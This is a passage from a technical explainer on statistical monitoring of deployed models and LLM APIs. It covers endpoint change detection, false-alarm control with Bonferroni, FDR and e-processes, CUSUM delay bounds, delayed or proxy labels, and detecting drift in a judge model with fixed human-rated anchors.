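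The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the test missed. Two providers said they could not share details, and two others did not answer.

The strongest argument for the method is its low cost. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that need longer outputs or more questions. In a controlled test with 290 deliberately altered models, it also separated changed from unchanged models better than either, with an AUC of 0.915 compared with 0.670 and 0.878. But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provided the probabilities the method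 needs.

This study compares each window with the one just before it, so the baseline is adaptive. A change that a provider introduced evenly over 30 days would be hard to detect. Even if it moved the average log probability by 3.0 in total, neighbouring days would differ by only about 0.1, far below the required 1.0.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that uses a static baseline and requires only the model's text. The method searches for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied as the most likely, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other even in its least random setting. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie. The researchers tested 53 endpoints with up to five prompts each. They collected 50 reference answers per prompt, then three new answers per prompt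 every day for 23 days.

The researchers measured the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each word. If a model used to give each of two words half the time and now always gives the same one, the distance is 0.5. Three answers can also agree by chance. When two words are equally likely, this happens one time in four, and the probability that it happens for all five prompts on the same day is about one in 1,000. To confirm a change, the researchers also required the average distance to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days. This makes a false alarm very unlikely but delays confirmation by several days.

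Monitoring detected changes on eight endpoints. One change matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Two others might be related to a similar notice about a DeepSeek model. At the average price of the monitored endpoints, hourly checks would cost $0.52 a year per endpoint.

Because the reference answers stay the same, a gradual change accumulates until the test can detect it. The operator must then decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable and, if so, collect a new reference. An operator who prefers an adaptive baseline for daily alerts can get some of the same protection by comparing it with a static baseline every month and updating the static baseline only after someone has checked a sample of recent outputs.

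## False alarms from repeated checking, and tests that limit them

A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm looks harmless if a team runs it once. If the team runs it daily for 30 days, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

Monitoring several metrics also raises the chance of a false alarm within a single day. With 14 independent metrics, each tested at the 5% level, at least one false alarm occurs on 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%, of days. Over 30 days the team runs 420 tests and should expect 21 false alarms. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that someone who checks a model's calibration every day at the 5% level will almost certainly get false alarms within a year, even if the model stays the same.

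### Corrections for many tests

The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the metrics are independent. It also makes each test less sensitive. If a fault moves one metric by three SDs, an uncorrected two-sided test detects it on the first day 85% of the time. Correcting for 14 tests lowers that to 53%, and correcting for all 420 tests in the month lowers it to 20%.

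A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alerts among all the alerts from a batch of tests. The usual method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, works as follows for 14 metrics and a 5% rate:

1. Sort the 14 p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed.)
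2. Compare the smallest with 5% × 1/14, the second with 5% × 2/14, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its cut-off, and send an alert for that metric and all those before it.

If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.010 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05, this method raises three alerts and Bonferroni raises one. The extra sensitivity is greatest when a fault affects several metrics together. When only one metric moves, the two methods are about equally sensitive.

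With a 5% false discovery rate, more than 5% of all alerts can be false over time. On a day when nothing has changed, every alert is false, and the method still gives at least one on up to 5% of such days. If something changes on one day in 100, the team can have about five days with only false alerts for each day with a real one.

Neither correction suits a monitor with no end date, because it has no total number of tests to divide by. A team could give each day a shrinking share of the 5%, such as 1/(1 × 2) on day 1, 1/(2 × 3) on day 2 and 1/(3 × 4) on day 3. These shares never add up to more than 1, so the overall 5% limit holds. But by day 365, the test would need a p-value below about 1 in 2.7 million. As Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, a Bonferroni correction must become ever more conservative when checking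 never ends.

### Testing as a bet

An e-process avoids this problem by keeping one running total of the evidence, which an operator can check after every output. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) surveys this approach, which treats a test as a betting game.

One kind of test tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 and bets on whether each output will be wrong. After each output, software multiplies the wealth by a factor that depends on whether the output was wrong. The gambler can choose any factors, as long as their expected value is at most 1 when the error rate is tolerable. The gambler then can't expect to make money if the error rate is tolerable, so a large gain is evidence that the rate is too high.

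Suppose a company tolerates an error rate of 5%. The wealth doubles after a wrong output and is multiplied by 0.947 after a correct one. At an error rate of exactly 5%, the expected factor is

0.05 × 2.0 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1

At 4% it is 0.99, and at 10% it is 1.05. The company sends an alert when the wealth reaches 100.

Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the false alarms. If the error rate stays tolerable, then for any α between 0 and 1,

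P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

An alert at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely. Suppose the gambler stops playing as soon as the wealth reaches 100. Nobody can make an unfavourable game profitable by choosing when to stop, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. If the gambler reaches 100 with probability q, those cases contribute at least 100 × q to the expected wealth, so q can't exceed 1%. This limit covers the whole run, so checking more often can't push the chance of a false alarm above 1%.

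The time to a correct alert depends on the average growth of the logarithm of the wealth. If the true error rate is 10%, this is

0.10 × ln 2.0 + 0.90 × ln 0.947 ≈ 0.0207 per output

and the wealth reaches 100 after roughly ln 100 / 0.0207, or 220 outputs. Single runs vary widely around that figure, with an SD of about 160 outputs. After 100 outputs, the wealth is 0.19 if 5 were wrong, 7.9 if 10 were wrong and 331 if 15 were wrong.

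Correcting for several metrics slows detection less here than it does with daily tests. With 14 e-processes, the company can apply a Bonferroni correction by raising the alert level from 100 to 1,400. If the true error rate is 10%, the alert then comes about 130 outputs later.

### Choosing the bets

The factors 2.0 and 0.947 are the best choice if the error rate rises to exactly 10%. For a rise to 7%, the best factors are 1.4 and 0.979.

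| True error rate | Outputs to alert, bets for 10% | Outputs to alert, bets for 7% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | may never come | 1,220 |
| 8% | 810 | 630 |
| 10% | 220 | 320 |
| 20% | 48 | 92 |

At 7%, the larger bets have an expected factor of 1.02, but that average depends on a few very lucky runs. In a typical run the wealth shrinks, and in more than a third of runs it never reaches 100. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) similarly warns that evidence stops growing when a classifier drifts in a direction that the bets were not designed to detect.

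A gambler who doesn't know what to expect can split the initial wealth between strategies. With half on each of two strategies, the total reaches 100 by the time either one alone would have reached 200. At a true rate of 10%, splitting adds at most about 34 outputs to the better strategy's delay.

The gambler can also adjust the bets while playing, as long as each bet depends only on earlier outputs. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) use a rule that bets more the further the observed error rate is above the tolerated rate, and bets nothing when it is below.

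### Monitors that run for years

A simple e-process becomes slow to detect a rise in errors after a long quiet period. Suppose the company uses the bets for a 10% error rate, and its assistant gives 2,000 answers a day with a 4% error rate. The wealth shrinks by about 2.4% per answer. If the error rate rose to 10% after 30 days, the wealth would take another 35 days to reach 100.

The rule used by Timans and colleagues prevents the loss, because it bets nothing while the observed rate is below 5%. But if the rate were 4% for 30 days and then rose to 10%, betting would not start for another six days, because the observed average would take that long to reach 5%. Using only recent outputs to set the bets shortens this wait.

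Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, show that if a monitor has no advance description of normal behaviour and limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, its average detection delay is infinite. The new behaviour would have counted as normal if it had been there from the start, and the monitor must usually stay silent forever on normal behaviour. It therefore has some chance of never detecting the change, even if it usually detects it quickly, and that chance makes the average infinite.

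For a monitor that runs for years, it often makes more sense to set a target for the average run length, the average time between false alarms when nothing changes. The company accepts that false alarms will happen and decides how often. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, do this by starting a new e-process after every output and adding up the wealth of all of them:

new total = factor × (old total + 1)

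The company sends an alert when the total reaches a level A. The total is like the money held by a gambler who receives one more unit before each bet. While the error rate is tolerable, the gambler's expected money is at most the amount received, so the total takes at least A outputs on average to reach A. The chance of a false alarm within the first m outputs is at most m / A.

Allowing one false alarm a year at 2,000 answers a day means setting A at 730,000. If the error rate rises to 10%, the alert comes after fewer than 700 answers on average, or about a third of a day, however long the system had run before the rise. These figures assume that staff mark every answer right or wrong. If they mark only 100 a day, A is 36,500 and the average delay is up to about five days.

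A second version replaces "old total + 1" with the larger of the old total and 1. On a logarithmic scale, this version is the CUSUM chart.

Some teams restart a test each time they update the system, but every restart adds another chance of a false result. If that chance is 5% each time, the probability of at least one false result across 100 independent restarts is 99.4%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows that this risk also accumulates for statistical certificates on a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. In its simulations, a single wealth process run through 100 updates without a reset had an error rate of 4.9%, within the permitted 10%.

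### False alarms and delays in experiments

Timans and colleagues tested their e-process on an image classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier had to flag unfamiliar images, and the researchers gradually added pictures of house numbers to its input. They monitored 101 flagging thresholds, tolerated an error rate of 10% and allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm at each threshold. They repeated the experiment 50 times and compared the e-process with a plain running average that gave an alert when it exceeded 10%.

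| Observations used | Delay, running average | Thresholds above the permitted false-alarm rate, running average | Delay, e-process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 408 | 4% | 563 |
| Last 200 | 180 | 4% | 355 |
| Last 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Last 10 | 37 | 73% | 394 |

The e-process gave no false alarms at any threshold. The running average had a shorter average delay, but false alarms were counted as negative delays, so part of the running average's advantage comes from alerts that were too early. The e-process was allowed false alarms in up to 10% of runs, so having none also suggests that it was stricter than necessary. The 10% limit is guaranteed for each threshold separately, so the guarantee doesn't cover an operator who switches between thresholds during a run.

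Kurečka and colleagues monitored simulated systems, such as communication protocols and robots moving on a grid, to see whether they still matched a probabilistic model of their behaviour. They studied 925 combinations of system, model error and tolerated margin, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps for each. In 148 combinations the system was within the margin, so any alert was a false alarm. The false-alarm rate stayed below the permitted 5% in all 148.

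In one test, an ideal monitor, given the system's true behaviour, raised an alert on 210,221 traces. A new monitor that averages the wealth of 300 betting strategies missed 5.0% of these, while two earlier designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%.

One of their examples shows how much the choice of bets matters. A robot moves left or right along a line of 13 cells, and a wind that the model leaves out pushes it to the right. The ideal monitor gives an alert after about 130 steps on average. A monitor that takes the robot's position into account needs 350. One that uses only the probability the model gave each outcome needs 1,200, and one that learns about every cell and direction separately needs 2,100. All of them have the same false-alarm guarantee. The last monitor is slow because it has to learn the wind's effect separately in every cell. A company that ran a separate e-process for each topic its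 assistant covers could have the same problem, with too few answers on most topics to learn from.

### The cost in speed

The main objection to these tests is that a well-tuned classical chart detects changes faster. Shin and colleagues note that if the operator knows exactly how outputs behave before and after a change, the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for its average run length. An e-process that must also work for other changes and other kinds of data can't improve on that delay.

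Farran's experiment supports the objection. It compared an e-process for calibration with seven detectors from a software library on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The e-process gave false alarms on 3.8% of streams and detected a sudden change after 77 observations on average. ADWIN, a detector that adjusts the length of its window, gave false alarms on 0.9% and took 27 observations on average. When the change began in a small part of the data and spread, the e-process took 1,919 observations and ADWIN took 115. The e-process would probably be even slower in a system that had been stable for months, because its bets adapt more slowly after a long quiet period.

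Operators often lack the knowledge needed to tune a detector. Shin and colleagues point out that many common methods need a good simulator or a long history of normal data to set the alert level, while an e-detector's level follows directly from the desired average run length. ADWIN limits false alarms within each window but not over an endless stream, so its low false-alarm rate over 2,500 observations may not last. Four of the other detectors gave false alarms on more than 90% of streams. Farran ran them with default settings, so this result shows the danger of using a detector without tuning it but is little evidence about how tuned detectors perform.

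In *Who Drifted* (2026), a rolling z-test gave false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams in one dataset. The paper also includes a fairer comparison, with a relative of the CUSUM that the researchers had calibrated beforehand. This test kept to its false-alarm limit but missed a subtle change that the e-process usually detected. Timans and colleagues report more mixed results. On data from a ship's turbine, a running average of the last 200 observations had no false alarms and a mean delay of 293, compared with 419 for the e-process. A running average of the last 10 observations exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate at 60% of thresholds. An operator who knew the right window in advance would have done better with the running average than with the e-process.

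A company with a long, clean baseline and a good idea of the likely fault therefore has little reason to give up its CUSUM. An e-detector is more useful for a new system, or when nobody can say what a fault would look like. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a compromise that sets the alert level from calibration data instead of using 1/α. This makes alerts quicker, but an unlucky calibration sample can push the false-alarm rate above its limit. Farran suggests running a faster detector with weaker control of false alarms alongside the e-process, as an early warning.

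### Conversations and changing prompts

Ville's inequality holds even when outputs are dependent, as long as every bet is fair given everything that has already happened. Conversations with a language model can easily break this condition. Suppose each customer asks five questions, and the assistant gets all five right for 95% of customers and all five wrong for the rest. The overall error rate is exactly the tolerated 5%, but once a customer's first answer is wrong, the next four will be wrong too, and the wealth doubles each time. If the alarm is set to go off at a wealth of 100, the chance of ever giving a false alarm rises from at most 1% to roughly 30%.

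In this example, the company can restore the guarantee by betting once per conversation on whether it contains an error. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, similarly recommends treating the whole interaction as the unit of analysis instead of a single prompt and response. This is harder when interactions have no clear end. Users adapt their next prompt to the last answer, and software agents feed the results of one step into the next. Xie argues that this dependence makes it hard to justify the exchangeability that conformal methods assume.

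Changing prompts also make it less clear what counts as a false alarm. If difficult questions arrive in bursts, the error rate may be 12% for an afternoon and 4% over the month. Timans and colleagues use an e-process that tests whether the expected error rate is tolerable at every step, so an alert that afternoon would be correct by their definition. A manager who had promised 5% over the month would call it a false alarm. The company has to decide whether to control the error rate at every step or over the month before it chooses the bets.

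Xie's paper is a discussion article, with no experiments and no ready-made test for long conversations. It recommends designing the monitoring and the confidence guarantees together, because an alert may mean that the old calibration no longer holds. The operator may then have to suspend the existing confidence limits and set new ones using data from after the change.

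## Late labels and changing judges: when the reference is unreliable

An operator can measure an error rate only against some reference, such as the eventual outcome, a person's verdict or a judge model's score. The tests described so far take that reference, or label, as given. But labels may arrive months late or cover only some of the outputs. The system's own predictions can alter them, and a judge model that supplies them can change without notice.

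### Labels that arrive late or for few cases

The wait for labels depends on the field. Solozobov (2026) explains in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that a card issuer learns of a fraudulent payment days or weeks later, when the customer reports it. Insurance claims can take months or years to settle, and some clinical outcomes take years to appear.

This delay can matter far more than the choice of test. An e-detector set to one false alarm a year can detect a rise in the support assistant's error rate to 10% within eight hours. If the marks arrive 30 days late, the assistant gives another 60,000 answers before the alert.

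Delays that vary from case to case also distort recent figures. If half the customers who receive a wrong answer complain within a week and the rest within a month, a week-old batch shows only half its errors. An operator who compares it with last month's final count will see a false improvement. Comparing batches at the same age avoids this.

Some labels never arrive, and whether a label arrives can depend on the system's own output. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the example of loans. A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its figures on defaults can't show that a model has begun to reject good applicants.

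The support assistant has the same problem if agents check only the 80 answers a day that score below the limit. Suppose they find 24 of these wrong, and 19 of the 1,920 released answers are also wrong. If errors among the released answers quadruple to 77, the agents still find 24 in 80. To notice the change, the company must also check a random sample of released answers. In a 5% sample, or 96 answers, each error found represents about 20 among all released answers. If the sample contains four errors, the estimated overall error rate is (24 + 4 × 20) / 2,000 = 5.2%, close to the true 5.05%. But on about one day in ten, the sample would contain at most one error even after the increase, so the company needs several days of samples to be sure.

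### Substitutes for labels

While they wait for labels, operators often watch quantities they can measure immediately, such as the mix of inputs or the average confidence score. These can change without the outputs getting worse. Suppose delivery questions fall from 70% to 40% of the assistant's traffic and refund questions rise from 30% to 60%. The PSI is 0.38, well above the usual cut-off of 0.25. But if the assistant is right 95% of the time on both topics, its accuracy has not changed.

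The same quantities can also stay the same while accuracy falls. In the earlier example of the outdated refund document, suppose 10% of questions concern the refund period. The mix of questions does not change, so the PSI is zero. Average confidence stays at 0.95, but accuracy drops from 95% to 85.5% because answers on that topic are now all wrong. Statisticians call this concept drift, meaning that the right answer to the same input has changed.

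Some monitoring software uses average confidence to estimate accuracy. The two are equal if the scores are calibrated. The open-source tool NannyML offers this method as confidence-based performance estimation. Solozobov describes it as circular because concept drift destroys the calibration that the estimate depends on. In the refund example, the estimate would still be 95%. If a model update lowered the average score to 0.85 without changing any answers, the estimate would fall by ten points even though accuracy was unchanged.

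Solozobov tested a combination of such substitutes on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial drift and simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. The combination detected changes in the inputs in every monitoring window, but it never detected a change in which transactions were fraudulent when the distribution of inputs stayed the same. A better detector would not have helped, because a fixed model that receives the same distribution of inputs produces the same distribution of outputs and scores.

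Medical imaging has both problems. A scanner upgrade may alter images in ways that the classifier ignores. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, which studies chest X-rays, therefore separates changes that a test can detect from those that affect the information the classifier uses and those that make its results worse. It also warns that nearly stable output probabilities do not prove safety, because calibration or accuracy for one group of patients may still fail. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which used X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged, performance was a poor guide to whether the images had changed, and detecting the change depended heavily on the sample size.

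In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor that tries to ignore harmless changes by measuring how much several predictive models disagree. Models that learned from the same data tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree where that data does not settle the answer. The monitor had few false alarms under harmless changes, and they also tested it on hospital data. But like checks for agreement among repeated samples, it would miss an error that all the models share.

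An operator can also look for weak points before release. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulate how the data arise, then weaken or strengthen one relationship in steps until the classifier's performance falls below an acceptable level. This identifies which changes would be dangerous, but not whether one has happened.

Another option is to use a professional's decision as a provisional label. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, says that hospitals can't determine sensitivity or positive predictive value in real time, and suggests comparing the software's findings with the radiologist's final report. But if the radiologist saw the software's finding first and tended to accept it, the agreement between them will overstate the software's accuracy.

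### Correcting cheap labels with a few human ones

A judge model can label every output within minutes, but its labels are biased. Prediction-powered estimation uses a small human-labelled sample to measure that bias and subtract it:

estimated error rate = judge's rate on unchecked outputs + (human rate − judge's rate) on checked outputs

Suppose people check 100 of a day's 2,000 answers and find five wrong. The judge flags nine of the same 100 and 8% of the other 1,900. The estimated error rate is 8% + (5% − 9%) = 4%. As long as the 100 answers are a random sample, this estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is.

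A bad judge still makes the estimate noisier, so the method has an adjustable weight, η, for the judge's labels:

estimate = η × judge's rate on unchecked outputs + human rate − η × judge's rate on checked outputs

With η = 0 the judge has no influence, and η = 1 gives the simple version above. Consider a judge that flags 80% of wrong answers and 4% of correct ones, when 5% of answers are really wrong:

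| Weight on the judge (η) | SD of the estimate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (human labels only) | 2.18 |
| 0.48 (the best value) | 1.74 |
| 1 | 2.26 |

Giving the judge full weight is slightly worse than leaving it out. With the best weight, 100 human labels and the judge together are as informative as 157 human labels alone.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. A corrected judge is also less useful for monitoring, because a working product usually has an error rate of a few percent. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a corrected judge had the greatest advantage over human labels alone when about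 half the outputs were good.

The operator also can't do without human labels entirely. If a judge picks longer answers more often, those answers may be better, or the judge may be biased towards length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that, under a standard model of such comparisons, the judge's choices alone can't reveal which explanation is right. The operator can use a few trusted labels to test an assumption about which one holds, or use a special design that shows the judge paired versions of the same item.

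*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to trigger alerts. Its monitor calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began and sends an alert when the bound exceeds the normal rate plus a tolerance. Like an e-process, the bound allows for repeated checking.

They tested it on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answering questions from several benchmarks. At each step, the monitor received one question with its true answer and 15 with synthetic labels from another model. From step 200, they added questions that a larger model had failed. The true average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alert came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and about step 530 without them. In runs with no harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its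 15% target.

Synthetic labels therefore shortened the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 220, so the monitor needed 30 fewer true labels. Both delays are long, partly because the monitor tracks the average since the start, and 200 good steps keep that average low. The quality of the labelling model made a larger difference. With a weight that adjusted to recent data, the alert came on average at step 509 for the weakest labelling model and step 450 for GPT-4.1. With the weight fixed at 1, the weakest model's labels led to an alert at step 528, almost no better than using no synthetic labels.

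The method can also slow detection. Because it subtracts one rate from another, its estimates can fall below 0 or above 1, and the statistical bound has to cover this wider range. Zhang and colleagues show that synthetic labels help only if they reduce the noise enough to offset the wider range. The experiment supplied a true label at every step. If human labels instead arrive a month late, the correction is a month old, and the operator has to assume the judge's bias has not changed since.

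### When a correct warning looks false

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome that later serves as its label. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to return within 30 days of discharge, and 40 of them would do so without extra care. Staff arrange follow-up appointments for all 100, which prevents half the readmissions. Only 20 patients return, so the model's alert precision appears to be 20% instead of 40%. More effective appointments would make it appear even lower. If staff later ignore the warnings, measured precision rises to 40% even though the model has not changed. Sepsis warnings have the same problem, since a patient treated in time may never deteriorate.

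Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compared ways to monitor such a readmission model. They considered three criteria:

- The model's average positive and negative predictive values stay above set levels. (Negative predictive value is the share of patients without a warning who do not return.)
- The same values stay above set levels within chosen groups of patients.
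- The predicted risks are not overconfident in any group, meaning closer to 0 or 1 than the true risk by more than a tolerance.

Each criterion can use data from ordinary care, where staff decide who gets an appointment, or from a trial that assigns appointments at random with known probabilities. That makes six procedures, all variants of the CUSUM. The researchers added a naive procedure that ignores the effect of treatment.

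The correction for the two criteria based on predictive values gives more weight to patients whose treatment, or lack of it, was unlikely. If 90 of the 100 flagged patients get an appointment and ten do not, each of the ten counts ten times in the estimate of what happens without an appointment. This works only if some flagged patients get no appointment, and those patients should not differ from the others in ways that the records miss. The more closely staff follow an accurate model, the fewer flagged patients go without an appointment.

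The overconfidence criterion avoids these weights because the readmission model predicts two risks for each patient, one with an appointment and one without. The monitor compares each outcome with the prediction for the care the patient received, so a patient who stays well because of the appointment no longer counts against the warning. With a tolerance of two percentage points, a patient who had an appointment and a predicted risk of 20% raises the running sum by 0.78 if they return and lowers it by 0.22 if they don't. If the prediction is right, the sum falls by an average of 0.02 per patient. If the true risk is 30%, it rises by an average of 0.08.

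Feng and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of sudden change, which differed in size, in the group of patients affected, and in whether the risk changed with or without an appointment. They set each procedure to have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 time points. The naive procedure was the fastest to detect changes that affected all patients, but only because the appointments had already lowered the apparent precision before the change. In some other cases it was among the slowest.

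Of the six corrected procedures, those that checked for overconfidence were consistently the most likely to detect the change, especially when it was small or limited to one group. This was true even though the researchers set alert levels in a way that made the other criteria more sensitive than usual. Random assignment helped only when the risk changed for patients with appointments, and it slowed detection when the risk changed for those without, because ordinary care left more patients in that group.

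The researchers concluded that checking for overconfidence with data from ordinary care was a reasonable choice for this model. The check needs no trial or preliminary study of how staff assign appointments, but it assumes that the records contain everything relevant that influences those decisions. An alert is also harder to interpret than a fall in precision, because the model may have been miscalibrated from the beginning. All these results come from simulated patients, so they are better evidence for the reasoning than for how fast a real hospital would detect a problem.

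### When the judge model changes

When a company uses a judge model as its reference, a fall in the average score may mean that the product got worse or that the judge's provider released a stricter version. The company wastes time if it rolls back a product that hasn't got worse, and customers keep getting bad answers if it mistakes a real decline for a change in the judge.

*Who Drifted* (June 2026), the work of Yitao Li, describes a way to tell these apart. A cheap judge scores every output and a stronger one scores a random 30%. An e-process, the betting test described earlier, watches for a fall in quality. A second e-process watches the strong judge itself, as follows:

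1. Before monitoring starts, set aside 200 outputs with human ratings. These are the anchors, and neither they nor their ratings ever change.
2. Have the strong judge score all the anchors, and record the average gap between its scores and the human ratings.
3. During monitoring, have the current judge score one randomly chosen anchor again after every five new outputs.
4. Bet on whether the gap has moved up or down from its original average.

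The judge's scores don't have to match human ratings, as long as the gap between them stays the same. If the judge used to score anchors 0.05 above the human ratings on average and now scores them 0.10 below, it has become stricter by 0.15. A decline in the product can't cause this shift, because the anchors stay the same.

Both tests may send an alert when the judge changes, since stricter scores also look like worse quality. A rule with a guard window of W outputs gives the verdict:

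- If neither test sends an alert, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor test sends one before the quality test does, or no more than W outputs after it, the judge has changed.
- If only the quality test sends one, or the anchor test follows more than W outputs later, the product has changed.

Li tried this on ratings of an assistant's answers and on ratings of summaries. Each run had 1,200 outputs, and Li changed the judge after the first 300. In some runs, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the others, Li kept the same model but told it to choose the lower score when in doubt.

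| Change to the judge | Guard window | Verdict "judge", assistant's answers | Verdict "judge", summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New version, more lenient | 300 | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt | 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | 150 | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

An alert for the new version typically took about 500 outputs, and ten runs ended without one. In a separate comparison, *Who Drifted* reports 97% detection of this change on the assistant's answers instead of 100%, apparently because two of the 60 alerts came before the judge had changed.

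On streams where nothing changed, the anchor test gave false alarms in 3% of runs, compared with 75% for the rolling z-test, which Li calls standard industry practice. The calibrated method related to the CUSUM detected the new version in only 8% of runs on the assistant's answers.

The new version produced zero misattributions because the quality test reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could never have triggered it. The stricter prompt does test the verdict, and its result depends on which alert comes first. With only 50 anchors, one scored every 20 outputs, and an artificial shift of 0.25, the rule wrongly blamed the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. A wider guard window allows more time for the anchor alert, but it also delays any verdict against the product.

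The judge calls cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every output. The cheap judge accounts for 12.5 points of this, the strong judge's sample for 30 and the anchors for 20. With a guard window of 300, the stricter-prompt runs on the assistant's answers cost 68 to 71%. A configuration costing 21% missed most real declines in quality. These figures exclude the cost of paying people to rate the anchors.

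### What the anchors cannot settle

When the judge and the product change together, the rule gives the verdict "judge" by design, because the quality test can't be trusted until someone has recalibrated it against the new judge. But half of the 120 stricter-prompt runs also contained a real decline in quality, and the table counts "judge" as the right verdict for those too. In those runs, the company would learn that its judge had changed but not that its product had become worse. A lenient judge can also hide a decline completely if it raises scores as much as the product's faults lower them.

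Even when the judge had not changed, the quality test missed many problems. In runs with a real decline, the rule correctly attributed the decline to the product in 41 of 60 runs on the assistant's answers, compared with 56 of 60 on the summaries. The anchors are also pooled across topics, so a change only in how the judge scores computer code, for example, would be harder to detect.

Fixed human ratings also go out of date. After the refund period changes, an anchor's high rating for the answer "30 days" is wrong. An unchanged judge that still accepts 30 days will match that rating, while a judge that applies the new rule will appear to have drifted. Li recommends having people re-rate the anchors periodically.

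A judge can also become less accurate without changing, when it meets new kinds of cases. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied judges that rated shopping conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation on a scale from 1 to 5. They repeatedly tuned the judges' prompts to match human ratings, then abruptly changed the mix of conversations. In one set of runs, the typical error of a GPT-5.4-nano judge with a tuned scoring guide rose from 0.37 points just before the change to 0.66 just after it. The published comparisons imply that with the untuned prompt, the error fell from about 0.83 to 0.62 over the same period. The tuned judge had probably been fitted too closely to the earlier conversations. Anchors from that earlier period would have shown no change for either judge.

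Only human ratings of current outputs can reveal this. When Kleinkop and colleagues retuned the scoring guide whenever the average error over the latest 20 ratings reached 0.4, the judge's overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 when they retuned it on a fixed schedule. But their experiment supplied an accurate human rating for every conversation immediately, and a company with such ratings would have little need for a judge model. When human ratings are limited, it makes sense to use some for the anchors and the rest for a random sample of new outputs, which can also correct the judge's estimate of the error rate.

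## Why alerts come late or never

Even with instant, correct labels and a perfectly tuned chart, an operator has to wait for an alert, because evidence of a change builds up one output at a time. Statisticians have worked out the shortest possible wait. Real delays are often much longer, and Anthropic and OpenAI have described several reasons in incident reports.

### The shortest possible delay

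In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden asked how quickly any test could detect a change if its false alarms had to be a given time apart on average. He judged each test by its worst case, in which the timing of the change and the data before it make detection as slow as possible.

Lorden proved that no test can have an average delay below a certain minimum, and that Page's CUSUM comes close to this minimum when false alarms are rare. George Moustakides later proved that a slightly modified CUSUM reaches the minimum exactly, whatever the false-alarm rate. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that these results assume independent outputs whose behaviour before and after the change is known. An operator who knows less about that behaviour should expect a longer delay.

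The minimum depends on how much information each output carries about the change. The measure of this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, K. If the share of low-scoring answers goes from p to q, then

K = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

A rise from 4% to 5% gives a K of 0.0012 per answer, and a rise from 4% to 8% gives 0.016. For small changes, K is roughly (q − p)² / [2p × (1 − p)], so halving the change cuts the information per answer to about a quarter.

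If the CUSUM adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and sends an alert when the sum reaches h, then

average run length × K ≈ e^h − h − 1

average delay ≈ (h − 1) / K

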